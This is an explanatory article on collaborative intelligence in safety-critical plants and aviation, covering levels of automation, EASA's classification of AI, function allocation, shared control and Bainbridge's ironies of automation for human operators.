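# Collaborative intelligence in safety-critical systems and the role of the human operator

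## What is collaborative intelligence, and which systems does it concern?

Collaborative intelligence is a way of designing systems so that people and artificial intelligence (AI) depend on each other to reach a goal. The term spread through business writing in the late 2010s, and safety engineers have since applied it to chemical plants, aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations. These systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Supporters want the operator, the person who monitors and controls the system while it runs, to keep working actively alongside the AI. There is also a serious case for the alternative, which is to automate the whole job.

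An operator in the control room of a formaldehyde plant has to keep the pressure in a tank steady. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and more has to flow in as a pump draws liquid out. If too little flows in, the pressure drops until the outside air crushes the tank. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides by Leva from Technological University Dublin, describes such a fault in a simulated plant, which unfolds over about a quarter of an hour. The nitrogen flow falls from 4 to 2 cubic metres an hour and a low-pressure alarm goes off. To keep the tank from imploding, the operator has to notice the alarm, find its source, plan a recovery and carry it out, for example by switching to a backup or taking a pump into manual control.

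The operator here runs a control loop. They measure the pressure, compare it with the pressure the tank should have, decide on a correction, act, and measure again. Normally, an automatic controller runs that loop continuously, while the operator runs a slower one around it to check that the controller still works. The fault stops the automatic loop, leaving only the operator's slower one.

The operator needs situation awareness to run it well. *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues, 2022) defines this, following the ergonomics researcher Endsley, as perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the tank, that means seeing the pressure fall, understanding that the nitrogen supply is at fault, and realising that the tank will fail if the pressure keeps falling. All this takes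 mental capacity, which is limited, and the share of it that a task uses is the task's mental workload. A single alarm leaves the operator enough capacity to think, but a harder scenario in the same simulator, in which the reactor overheats, sets off more than fifteen alarms.

An operator is in the loop if the backup comes on only when they switch it on. They are on the loop if software makes the switch while they watch and can stop it. They are out of the loop if they do neither, or if they are supposed to be watching but have lost track of what the software is doing. An operator can go from on the loop to out of it without any change to the design. The popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. Leva remarks that people most often use it for a reviewer who confirms or rejects what an AI has flagged, and that this arrangement often works badly. She contrasts it with automation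 in which the person can step in, act, and steer the whole workflow.

### From a management book to the control room

The term owes much of its popularity to a management book, *Human + machine* (Daugherty and Wilson, 2018). Daugherty and Wilson argued that firms which use machines only to displace workers will not get the most out of AI. They described six roles, three for people and three for machines. People train machines, explain their results to others and sustain the machines by keeping them in working order. Machines amplify what people can do, interact with them, and embody skills in physical form, as a robot arm does.

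The phrase is older than the book. Epstein used it in the title of a 2015 paper, *Wanted: Collaborative intelligence*, which Schleiger, Mason and colleagues (2024) cite in *Collaborative Intelligence*, a review from Australia's science agency, CSIRO. But the book set the tone, which was commercial rather than concerned with safety. The review also cites a 2018 forecast that organisations investing in collaboration between people and AI would raise their revenues by 38% within five years.

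Leva and Luca Podofillini, of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, brought the idea into safety engineering in a 2020 conference paper. They kept the contrast between AI that works with people and AI that replaces them, but asked how to assess the performance and reliability of a person who works with such a system. *Human Performance Assessment Challenges and Opportunities in Collaborative Intelligence Scenarios* (Leva and Podofillini, 2023) covers the same subject. Their question is the right one for safety-critical systems. A firm can try a new division of work and reverse it if sales suffer, but trial and error at a chemical plant could destroy tanks, so its engineers need some estimate of human error before the system goes live.

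Much of the later work ran through CISC, short for Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical systems, a training network with EU funding that Technological University Dublin coordinates. According to CORDIS's *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical systems*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, its purpose was to train 14 researchers. The entry names four kinds of work that such a system requires:

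- modelling how the plant or process behaves;
- monitoring how people and automation interact;
- using data analysis and AI to support decisions or anticipate critical situations;
- managing the legal and ethical problems of sensors that record workers' bodies.

It also states that AI should be able to collaborate with people rather than replace them. The CISC network took this as a premise and did not set out to find out whether replacement might be safer.

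CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes three kinds of test site where the researchers worked. At a pilot factory in Mullingar, Ireland, and at the University of Kragujevac, they studied how a person working with a robot can best oversee or teach it. The second kind was a large vehicle plant, where the team planned to model workers' performance against the complexity of their tasks. The third was the control room, for which they had data from a real one serving the oil and gas industry and a simulator from the Politecnico di Torino. The simulator was the source of the tank scenario and later the setting for an experiment on AI support. At every site, the operator was to stay responsible for what CORDIS calls the high-level cognitive actions.

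The broadest survey of the field, *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* (Ramos et al., 2024), also came out of CISC. The network funded the review, which covers 91 papers, and Leva is one of its authors. It starts from the position that human experts should not be replaced in safety-critical systems, and is best read as a survey by people who support the approach.

### What counts as collaboration

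Researchers do not agree on a definition of collaborative intelligence, and the differences affect what can be tested. Ramos and colleagues report two earlier definitions. Akata and colleagues (2020) defined "hybrid intelligence" as a combination of human and machine intelligence that strengthens human abilities and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. Sendhoff and Wersing (2020) preferred "cooperative intelligence" and defined it more broadly, as a state of a system that lets several agents, human or not, form a relationship. Those agents may pursue a common goal, but they may also just benefit from each other and coexist.

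Ramos and colleagues' definition requires human and machine intelligence to be interdependent and to interact to achieve a goal. It excludes cases in which the two work on the same goal independently. For example, an operator watching the tank's gauge and a separate program ready to shut the plant down are both safeguards, but they are not collaborating if nothing passes between them.

Akata's definition requires the collaboration to succeed, so nobody could say whether a control room had hybrid intelligence without first comparing the person and machine together with each alone. CSIRO's explanation for the public also requires success, defining collaborative intelligence as creating something better together than either could alone. The definition from Ramos and colleagues applies whether or not the arrangement helps. This is an advantage for safety, because a harmful arrangement then counts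 as a failure of collaborative intelligence. The other two definitions would exclude that arrangement, which would make collaborative intelligence look better than it is.

The drawback of the interaction-based definition is its breadth, since an ordinary low-pressure alarm and the person who answers it arguably qualify. In an open peer review of the preprint by Schleiger and colleagues, Rezazade Mehrizi asked what would *not* be collaborative intelligence, and whether the term names a state of technology or a relation between technology and people. The definition points to a relation. The same recommendation program could be part of a collaboration if the operator checks its recommendations against the gauges, but hardly if the operator accepts them all.

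Schleiger and colleagues defined collaborative intelligence much more narrowly. They required complementary strengths that improve the outcome, a shared objective in which the two contributions merge into one output, and interaction in both directions over time. This excludes a single question and answer, as well as a simple division of labour. Of 1,250 documents, 19 met the criteria, describing 16 applications. Thirteen of those were prototypes or proofs of concept, and the three that had reached the public were a music tool, a bot that co-wrote horror stories on Twitter, and a robotic workstation. One prototype, DroneResponse, came closer to safety-critical work. It has rescue teams and semi-autonomous drones exchange mission plans and news of changes on the ground. The search ended in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the reviewers added that large language models, the technology behind such chatbots,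 largely fit their criteria.

### Two directions of help

Ramos and colleagues sort their 91 papers by whether the machine assists the person or the person assists the machine. In 75 of them, the machine assists the person. It may monitor the person and the task for signs of danger, add to the person's strength through an exoskeleton, or work beside them as a cobot, a robot built to share a workspace with people.

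A robot cell in the review shows how such assistance works. Two depth sensors and a thermal camera monitor the area. Software combines distance and temperature into a single image, and a neural network draws a box around anything it classes as a person. A controller then uses how fast the gap between robot and person is closing, their speeds, and the temperature of the nearest surface, which helps to distinguish a human from an object. It applies five rules to rate the risk as low, medium or high and slows the robot accordingly, without any action from the worker. The system produced 2.4% false positives with both kinds of sensor, compared with 36.87% with depth alone and 64.35% with temperature alone. Each false positive can cause a needless stop.

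In the other 16 papers, the person assists the machine by labelling data, demonstrating a task or checking the machine's behaviour. One team taught a robot arm an assembly movement from repeated human demonstrations. Another built a safety monitor for crewed deep-sea submersibles, with people labelling only selected samples to save them time.

One example of collaborative intelligence is a system that helps operators diagnose alarm floods, in which alarms come faster than an operator can deal with them. Its designers set the threshold at more than ten error messages a minute. An algorithm searches the alarm log for patterns and builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more likely. Operators view the diagram on a screen, where they can mark a suggested root cause as right or wrong or redraw the links, and the program uses their corrections when it builds the next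 version. Because the operators add knowledge of the plant that the log does not contain, they should get a better diagnosis in the next flood.

People who help an AI do not always stay in the loop. Ramos and colleagues describe a scheme for training an AI agent by trial and error in which a human supervisor blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. Because a person could not feasibly watch the whole training, the researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the supervisor's decisions, so the supervisor was no longer needed. Schleiger and colleagues exclude cases in which people teach an AI so that it can later do the task without them, and on this point their definition fits CISC's stated aims better. In 13 of the 16 papers, people help during the learning phase. In the other three, they help a system already in use, and in one of those the help is involuntary because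 a headset reads the worker's brain signals for signs of an emergency.

### What the 91 papers cover

Ramos and colleagues searched five databases for work published between 2006 and 2023 on collaborative intelligence, AI and safety. They kept papers from highly ranked conferences and journals and left out anything unrelated to industrial applications or safety-critical industries. Nothing they found dated from before 2014, and most of it appeared from 2019 on. A tally of the tables in their review gives this spread:

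| Field of application | Papers |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 31 |
| Not specified | 23 |
| Automotive | 17 |
| "Industrial environment" | 9 |
| Aviation | 4 |
| Rail | 2 |
| Maritime | 2 |
| Nuclear | 1 |
| Nuclear and aviation | 1 |
| Autonomous systems | 1 |

Manufacturing, mostly with robots, is the largest group but makes up only a third of the papers. Aviation, rail, shipping and nuclear power account for ten papers. No paper is labelled as chemical industry; the alarm-flood study is listed under "industrial environment".

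The search terms may explain part of this imbalance. "Collaborative" is a common word in robotics, while people who study control rooms tend to write about alarm management or decision support, so their papers would be easier to miss. Ramos and colleagues also acknowledge that they analysed only a sample of the relevant literature. Even so, the imbalance limits what anyone can claim about safety-critical work in general. A cobot mainly endangers the person within its reach, the danger develops in a moment, and slowing or stopping the arm usually removes it. The operator at the tank faces a fault that unfolds over minutes, out of sight, and has to work out its cause before choosing an action. A pilot in flight cannot stop the aircraft. Good results in collision avoidance are therefore weak evidence that AI helps people diagnose problems under pressure.

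Testing was also limited. Most of the proposed solutions address one component of a larger system, and only a minority of the papers report trials in several real settings. The papers rarely assess whether the training and test data represented the conditions of use.

### Is there anything new in it?

Ramos and colleagues write that the approach is not new, but that a "human-centric" view of AI has become more prominent. History supports them, since Crowley and colleagues trace research on collaborative AI back more than 40 years. One of their examples, R1, would easily meet the interaction-based definition. It was a program of about 500 rules that salespeople at the Digital Equipment Corporation used in the 1980s to configure computers. The salesperson described what the customer needed, and the program worked out a set of compatible parts. The company earned back its investment tenfold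 within a year.

Collaborative intelligence also has many rival names. Schleiger and colleagues list human-robot teams, human in the loop, hybrid intelligence and collective intelligence, and find little consensus on how they differ. Morley, another open reviewer of their preprint, pointed out that industries such as healthcare mostly say "augmented intelligence".

Shneiderman, and separately Cabitza and colleagues, object to the word "collaborative" because they consider an AI that supports people and leaves them in control to be a tool. Schleiger and colleagues reply that collaborators need not be equals, since a paper's co-authors are collaborators even though the first author decides what goes in. The comparison works less well for a tank, because a recommendation program cannot be held responsible for an implosion as a co-author can for a bad paragraph. Crowley and colleagues more usefully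 ask how the partners share authority. One partner may overrule the other, as in an aircraft crew, each may make the final decision in its own area, or both may start tasks as they see fit. The word "collaborative" covers all three arrangements, but the differences between them matter a great deal to the operator at the tank.

Since R1, machines have become able to learn from the people who use them. Crowley and colleagues explain that expert systems like R1 never spread widely, largely because writing down human expertise as rules cost so much. An alarm system that improves when operators correct it avoids some of that cost. In this respect, the term "collaborative intelligence" describes something that older automation mostly lacked. In other respects, it is a new name for old questions. Leva's own list of open challenges starts with function allocation, which means deciding which parts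 of a task the person and the machine each do, and with preserving the operator's situation awareness. Human-factors researchers were studying both long before the term was in use, so their findings on pilots and control-room operators, including the unfavourable ones, are also evidence about collaborative intelligence.

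## How does it differ from full automation?

In full automation, the machine does the whole job and handles its own failures. Few plants go that far. To replace the operator at the tank, engineers would have to automate noticing the nitrogen fault, finding its cause, choosing a response and carrying it out. Collaborative intelligence leaves part of this work to a person and makes the machine's part depend on what the person does. Many designs fall between no automation and full automation, and researchers have been trying to put them in order since the 1970s.

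### Levels of automation

The best-known ordering comes from Sheridan and Verplank, who wrote a report in 1978 on controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. Their scale has ten levels, roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
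5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

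The word "automatic" could describe any level from 5 up, but these levels differ a great deal for the operator. A level 5 system acts only if the operator agrees, whereas a level 6 system acts unless the operator objects. If the operator is away from the desk when the tank's pressure falls, a level 5 system would wait while the tank failed, but a level 6 system would act, which saves the tank if the diagnosis is right and may cause new trouble if it is wrong. From level 7 to level 9, the computer has the same power over the plant, but the operator knows less and less about what it does.

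The scale is mostly about choosing and acting. It leaves out who collects the information and who interprets it. Two control rooms could both be at level 4 even if one operator sees every raw gauge reading and the other sees only what a program has selected. The second operator is much less able to judge the recommendation.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, from low to high. For example, in a plant where sensors collect all the data, the operator interprets it and decides what to do, and motors move the valves at a click, gathering information and carrying out actions are highly automated, while analysis and decision-making are hardly automated at all.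 The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Designers were to judge each option mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### One tank, five designs

Engineers could build the response to the falling tank pressure in at least five ways:

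| Design | Who notices? | Who diagnoses? | Who decides? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Diagnostic support | Machine | Machine suggests causes, operator judges | Operator | Operator |
| Action by consent | Machine | Machine | Machine recommends, operator approves | Machine |
| Action unless vetoed | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the operator objects in time | Machine |
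| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Under manual control, the operator has to look at the right gauge before the tank fails. With diagnostic support, an alarm sounds and a program ranks a failed nitrogen supply as a more likely cause than a faulty gauge. The operator checks this against a second gauge and switches to the backup by hand.

In the consent design, the program displays a prompt to open the backup supply and waits for the operator to click to accept. This is quick, but an operator who accepts without checking adds only a delay. In the veto design, the program displays a notice that it will open the backup in, say, sixty seconds unless the operator cancels, so a busy operator can let it proceed without responding.

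Full automation requires more than removing the operator's veto. If the backup fails too, the machine has to try something else, such as stopping the pump so that no more liquid leaves the tank. If two pressure sensors disagree, it has to determine which is correct. Most of the difficulty lies in foreseeing such cases or building a machine that can handle unforeseen ones.

Any of the three designs in the middle of the table could be collaborative intelligence under Ramos and colleagues' interaction-based definition. Whether they are depends on how the operator uses the program, which the table does not show. An operator who tells the program that the backup valve is stuck, and gets a new plan in return, is collaborating with it.

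Levels of automation also predict operator performance poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real life. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks and towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The levels are still useful for describing what a design does.

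### Cooperation and collaboration in EASA's scheme

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its classification of AI on the four functions. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA sorts systems by what the AI does and how much authority the "end user", such as a pilot or controller, keeps. Authority here means the ability of the user or the AI to make decisions without the other's approval.

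| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the end user to choose an action | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions, and may select them, under the end user's direction | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, and the end user can override it when alerted | Limited |
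| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable |

EASA has since added Level 0 for AI that processes information but neither deals directly with the end user nor has any link to decisions. The 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending it to Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or not there at all. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency is still turning the scheme into binding rules.

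EASA uses several tests to distinguish cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps the end user reach their own goal. It follows a division of tasks that the designers set in advance, and reports back on what it does. EASA's example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on the approach. The pilot and the assistant do not need a shared picture of the situation, and communication between them is not essential.

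In collaboration, the human and the AI pursue a shared goal. They share situation awareness, adjust their strategy and swap tasks as events unfold, so they have to communicate well. One example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the only human pilot on board and agrees with them who will do what. EASA says an AI has no situation awareness in the human sense, only a "situation representation". In practice, the AI's data and the pilot's understanding have to match on important points, such as which of them is controlling the speed.

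At both levels, the end user must be able to intervene in every decision or action. The difference is that a collaborating AI may make some decisions without prior approval.

EASA wrote the scheme for aviation, but it can also be applied to the tank. The consent design would be cooperation, because the operator decides and the machine carries it out. The veto design would probably be cooperation too, as long as the operator follows each decision and can stop it. To count as collaboration, the program would need to discuss the plan with the operator and, for example, take over the tank while the operator dealt with the reactor. Giving the machine more power would not be enough. If the operator attended only when an alert came, the design would be at Level 3A.

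EASA's "collaboration" is therefore much narrower than the interaction-based definition of collaborative intelligence, and closer to the stricter definition of Schleiger and colleagues. Engineers and regulators may mean quite different machines by "collaborative".

### Who should do what?

All these schemes describe a division of work without saying which division is best. The classic answer dates from 1951, when a committee under the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control. It included a list of what people and machines each did better:

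| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
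| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Function allocation then looks simple. Designers break the job into steps and give each step to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. At the tank, a machine would monitor the pressure, because that is repetitive, and the operator would work out why it was falling.

Some of the list's entries are out of date. Computers now store far more than people do, and they recognise many patterns well. But a general comparison of people and computers is little help in deciding which should do a particular job. In *Collaboration with Automation*, Drogoul and Palanque (2024) describe an image-recognition system for finding debris on runways. It found 1,566 objects, missed 215 (about 12% of the total) and raised 134 false alarms. They call this poor for a safety-critical system, which seems right,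 but they give no figure for human inspectors. Without one, neither the list nor the test shows whether people or the system should look for debris.

In a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods raised a deeper objection to Fitts's method, which is nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that automation changes the work that remains and creates new work, while the method assumes that a machine can take over a step without changing the rest of the job.

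Suppose a program takes over the diagnosis at the tank. The operator must now judge the program's diagnosis, which requires knowing what data it uses, which faults it cannot recognise and how it behaves when a sensor fails. They also get less practice at diagnosing faults themselves, a skill they will need when the program is wrong. Judging the program and staying in practice were not in the original list of steps, so the designers never allocated these tasks to anyone.

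Dekker and Woods also directed this criticism at the four-function model, since it divides the work into steps that can each be automated to a different degree. The criticism is only partly fair, because Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and for that reason proposed judging designs by their effects on the operator. Both sides agree that automation changes what people do, but they disagree about whether a model made of separate stages can capture that change. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation would get along, and to spend less effort on dividing control between them.

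Designers still have to divide the work between people and machines. An engineer who specifies a tank's backup valve must decide whether a program or a person opens it, and being told to "make them get along" does not settle that. De Winter and Dodou defended Fitts's list in 2014 partly on these grounds, arguing that it had lasted because it was simple, plausible and general. EASA, the European aviation regulator, also asks applicants to break the work down into tasks and document who does each one, including in scenarios where the AI performs badly.

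Both points are compatible if designers treat an allocation as a first guess. They can draft it by comparing abilities, list the checking and coordination it creates, and then watch operators work with a prototype, ideally in trials where the AI fails. EASA's guidance allows for this because it calls for end users to be involved from planning through to approval. Engineers then have an initial design to build and can revise the allocation in response to Dekker and Woods's objection.

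### Allocation that changes during operation

A division of work that suits a quiet shift may fail during an alarm flood. Adaptive automation lets the division change while the system runs. The idea is old, and *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes its origins in a history of the field. The trigger for a change may be an event in the plant, a drop in the operator's performance or a measurement of the operator's mental state. In a variant called adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task.

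EASA calls the full set of tasks that the AI could ever perform the "allocation scheme", and the set it has at a given moment the "allocation pattern". An AI that manages altitude might adjust only the speed during the cruise, but also control flaps, thrust and attitude during the climb. These are two patterns within one scheme. The scheme is fixed in both cooperation and collaboration, so the AI cannot acquire a task that nobody approved. The pattern is set beforehand in cooperation but changes dynamically in collaboration.

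In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues propose treating the air traffic controller and the AI as one unit in which roles shift constantly. The AI would take routine, high-volume tasks, and the controller would quickly take over in an emergency. They contrast this with "human-AI teaming", in which they say roles are usually fixed. EASA, however, includes its dynamic form of collaboration under that term.

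The proposal also has two aims that conflict, and the conflict is unresolved. Pham and colleagues want either the human or the AI to be in control, whichever is more capable at that moment, but they also want the human to keep final authority. Both aims can't be met when an overloaded controller refuses help, because the AI must either override the refusal or leave the less capable party in control.

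Changing the allocation also creates work. The operator has to keep track of who has which task, and anyone who gets a task back has to catch up on what has happened to it. A badly chosen trigger adds to this work. Suppose the program takes over the tank when alarms exceed ten a minute and returns it when they fall below ten. If the rate hovers around ten, control of the tank will pass back and forth, perhaps several times in a few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by setting two limits, so that the program takes over above ten, for instance, and hands back only below four. The operator then has to know both limits to predict what the program will do.

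### Shared control

In all the arrangements so far, either the person or the machine performs a task at a given moment. In shared control, both act on the same thing at once and the system blends their inputs. A simple version is:

u = a × human input + (1 − a) × machine input

Here u is the command that reaches the equipment, and a is the person's share of control, from 0 (the machine has full control) to 1 (the person does). Suppose the operator sets the nitrogen valve to 80% open, the machine calculates 40%, and a is 0.75. The valve opens to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. If every setting from 40% to 80% is safe, the blend is safe too, and it reduces the effect of errors by either the operator or the machine.

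Blending the operator's input with the machine's works only when every command between the two is also safe. Suppose a remote operator steers a vehicle 20 degrees to the left of a rock while the machine steers 20 degrees to the right. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and left counted as negative, the blended command is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0. The vehicle drives straight into the rock, although either input alone would have missed it.

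People also counteract the machine's steering. To turn 20 degrees left while this machine steers 20 degrees right, the operator would have to steer 60 degrees left, since 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × 20 = −20. If the machine then switches to steering 20 degrees left as well, the command jumps to −40 degrees, twice what the operator wanted. If it switches off and leaves the operator with full control, the command becomes −60 degrees. Either change can be as dangerous as the original conflict, because the operator's input still includes the correction for it.

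Two people sharing control can also work against each other. Airbus airliners with sidesticks add the two pilots' inputs together. On Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, which crashed in 2014, the co-pilot pulled back on his stick during the stall while the captain at times pushed forward on his. The aircraft has a warning for simultaneous inputs and a button that lets one pilot take priority.

Designers of shared control use similar remedies. They can make the disagreement noticeable, for example by having the machine apply force to the steering wheel so that the driver feels it. They can also have the system stop blending the inputs when they differ too much and give one side priority, but then they must decide which side that should be in an emergency.

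EASA rules that a task may belong to the end user or to the AI, but never to both at the same time. In its example of a pilot and an AI descending together, the AI manages the speed with throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls the attitude and trim. This keeps them from operating the same control at once, but their tasks still affect each other. If the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows down and the AI has to add thrust, so each still needs information about the other's goals.

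### A teammate or a tool?

Those who want AI to behave like a teammate start from that need. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that good teams rest on a tacit agreement to work towards shared goals and keep each other informed. An automated teammate would have to make its status and intentions obvious, behave predictably, accept direction, form an adequate idea of what the people around it intend, and negotiate over goals when circumstances changed. They did not claim that existing machines met these challenges.

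Hollnagel and Woods's work on joint cognitive systems also supports this view. They treat the person and the machine as one system and ask how well that system keeps control of the process. An excellent diagnostic program and an excellent operator can make a poor joint system if the operator cannot tell what the program has already ruled out. Pham and colleagues similarly describe the AI as part of a unified system, and more than a tool or partner.

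Shneiderman thinks the teammate is the wrong model. He argues that people, not machines, are responsible for what happens, and that a designer who models a machine on a human colleague may neglect the controls and displays that people need. He also rejects the assumption, built into the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. He treats automation and control as separate scales, so a design can be high on both. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. A piano offers much control and little automation, and an airbag the reverse.

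Drogoul and Palanque's classification gives Shneiderman's worry some support. It describes seven relationships between people and systems, in which the system's role grows from mere object through tool, assistant and partner until it directs the person. With a tool, the person is inside the loop, and with an assistant, the person supervises from above it. With a partner, the person can be outside the loop whenever the system performs a task by itself. Drogoul and Palanque expect aviation to allow only the first three relationships (object, tool and assistant) in the coming years.

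In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) looks for a compromise. He accepts that AI can become a collaborator, though he says current systems are not effective ones, and he takes seriously the concern that the team metaphor could lead people to lose control. He therefore argues that humans must keep the leading role and make the final decision. This settles who has authority, but it also removes much of the difference between a teammate and a very capable tool.

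Shneiderman's view of the machine as a tool and Klein and colleagues' view of it as a teammate differ less on authority than the metaphors suggest. Suppose the operator wants to keep the pump running because the reactor needs the liquid, while the program predicts that the tank will fail in four minutes. Shneiderman's tool would display the prediction clearly and leave the choice to the operator. Klein and colleagues' teammate would also accept direction, but it would first try to find out why the operator wanted the pump on, and might suggest running it more slowly. Both designs need a clear display and a way to stop the machine.

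The tool and teammate approaches differ mainly over whether the machine should have a model of the operator's intentions. With such a model, the operator might not have to explain a plan in the middle of an alarm flood, whereas a tool would leave all the coordination to them. The model would also make the software more complicated, and Drogoul and Palanque point out that complex software tends to fail more often. A wrong guess about the operator's plan could be worse than no guess. For the tank, the tool is the better starting point, because a display of the predicted time to failure and the effect of slowing the pump would provide much of the benefit without guessing. The case for a teammate is stronger for the lone pilot, who has to fly, navigate and talk to controllers at once and has no colleague to take over a task.

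## Why do people fail when they are left only to monitor?

In the veto design for the tank, the operator only has to watch and object if something looks wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people are bad at this job and that good automation can make them worse at it. She drew mainly on process plants like this one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

She argues that a designer who sees operators as slow and unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These may have little in common except their difficulty, and nobody chose them to make a sensible job for a person. The operator also has to cope with the designer's own mistakes.

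The operator's remaining job is to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge calls this monitoring humanly impossible, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Mackworth's own results were less absolute. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the figure barely changed. But an operator who misses a quarter of the warning signs is still a poor safeguard for a tank, so Bainbridge's practical conclusion that monitoring has to be left to an alarm still holds.

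Somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen it work for years is unlikely to check it. Making operators keep a log of the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy figures without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose the nitrogen line slowly clogs. The automatic controller keeps the pressure steady by opening the valve wider, until the valve can open no further. An operator watching the pressure gauge then sees what looks like a sudden fault, though it began hours earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements of this kind, and to fail in obvious ways.

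It is also odd to ask a person to check the computer, because the plant installed it to make certain decisions faster and more accurately than people do. Nobody can verify those decisions as they happen, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, perhaps without any good basis.

Taking over is even harder. An experienced operator changes the flow in a process with a few well-judged adjustments and it settles quickly at its new level, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so years of watching can turn an expert back into something like a beginner. If the tank's pressure swings after such an operator adjusts the valve, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they turned the valve too far.

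The knowledge needed for diagnosis also fades. People learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare like this. The nitrogen fault takes about a quarter of an hour to make the tank fail, so an operator who starts without a picture of the process could still be forming one when that happens. The operator also needs more skill than usual at this point, because an abnormal process calls for unusual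 actions.

Training can replace only part of the lost practice. No instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence to handle what the instructions did not cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the human-factors profession, which uses training, procedures, design and automation to control the variation in how people work. The paper argues that few of those measures would succeed if people did not vary their work to make the measures fit. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, since they get so little practice from ordinary work.

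Bainbridge still wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and cheap. She argued that failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. To maintain the skills that operators do need, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was not possible. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one automated plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

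### Out of the loop in the laboratory

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and cases. Endsley and Kiris tested part of the argument in a 1995 experiment on the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", the difficulty people have in taking over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system at five levels of automation, from manual control through advice, consent and veto designs to full automation.

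When the expert system failed, people who had been working under full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than people who had been deciding for themselves. Their loss of awareness was mainly in understanding what the information meant, though they had still taken it in. The effects were smaller at the intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. If they were right, a clear display of the tank's pressure is not enough, because an operator can see the number fall without thinking about what it implies.

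The experiment isolates this effect well, but it used only one laboratory task and could not measure how skills fade over years. A follow-up by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates the result. Thirty people performed a control task that changed as they worked, and the automation failed several times. They did best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made them worse at recovering from failures. When the computer chose between the options, they had a lower workload and better situation awareness. Handing over a decision therefore does not always reduce understanding, and automating only the actions can still leave people unready to perform them.

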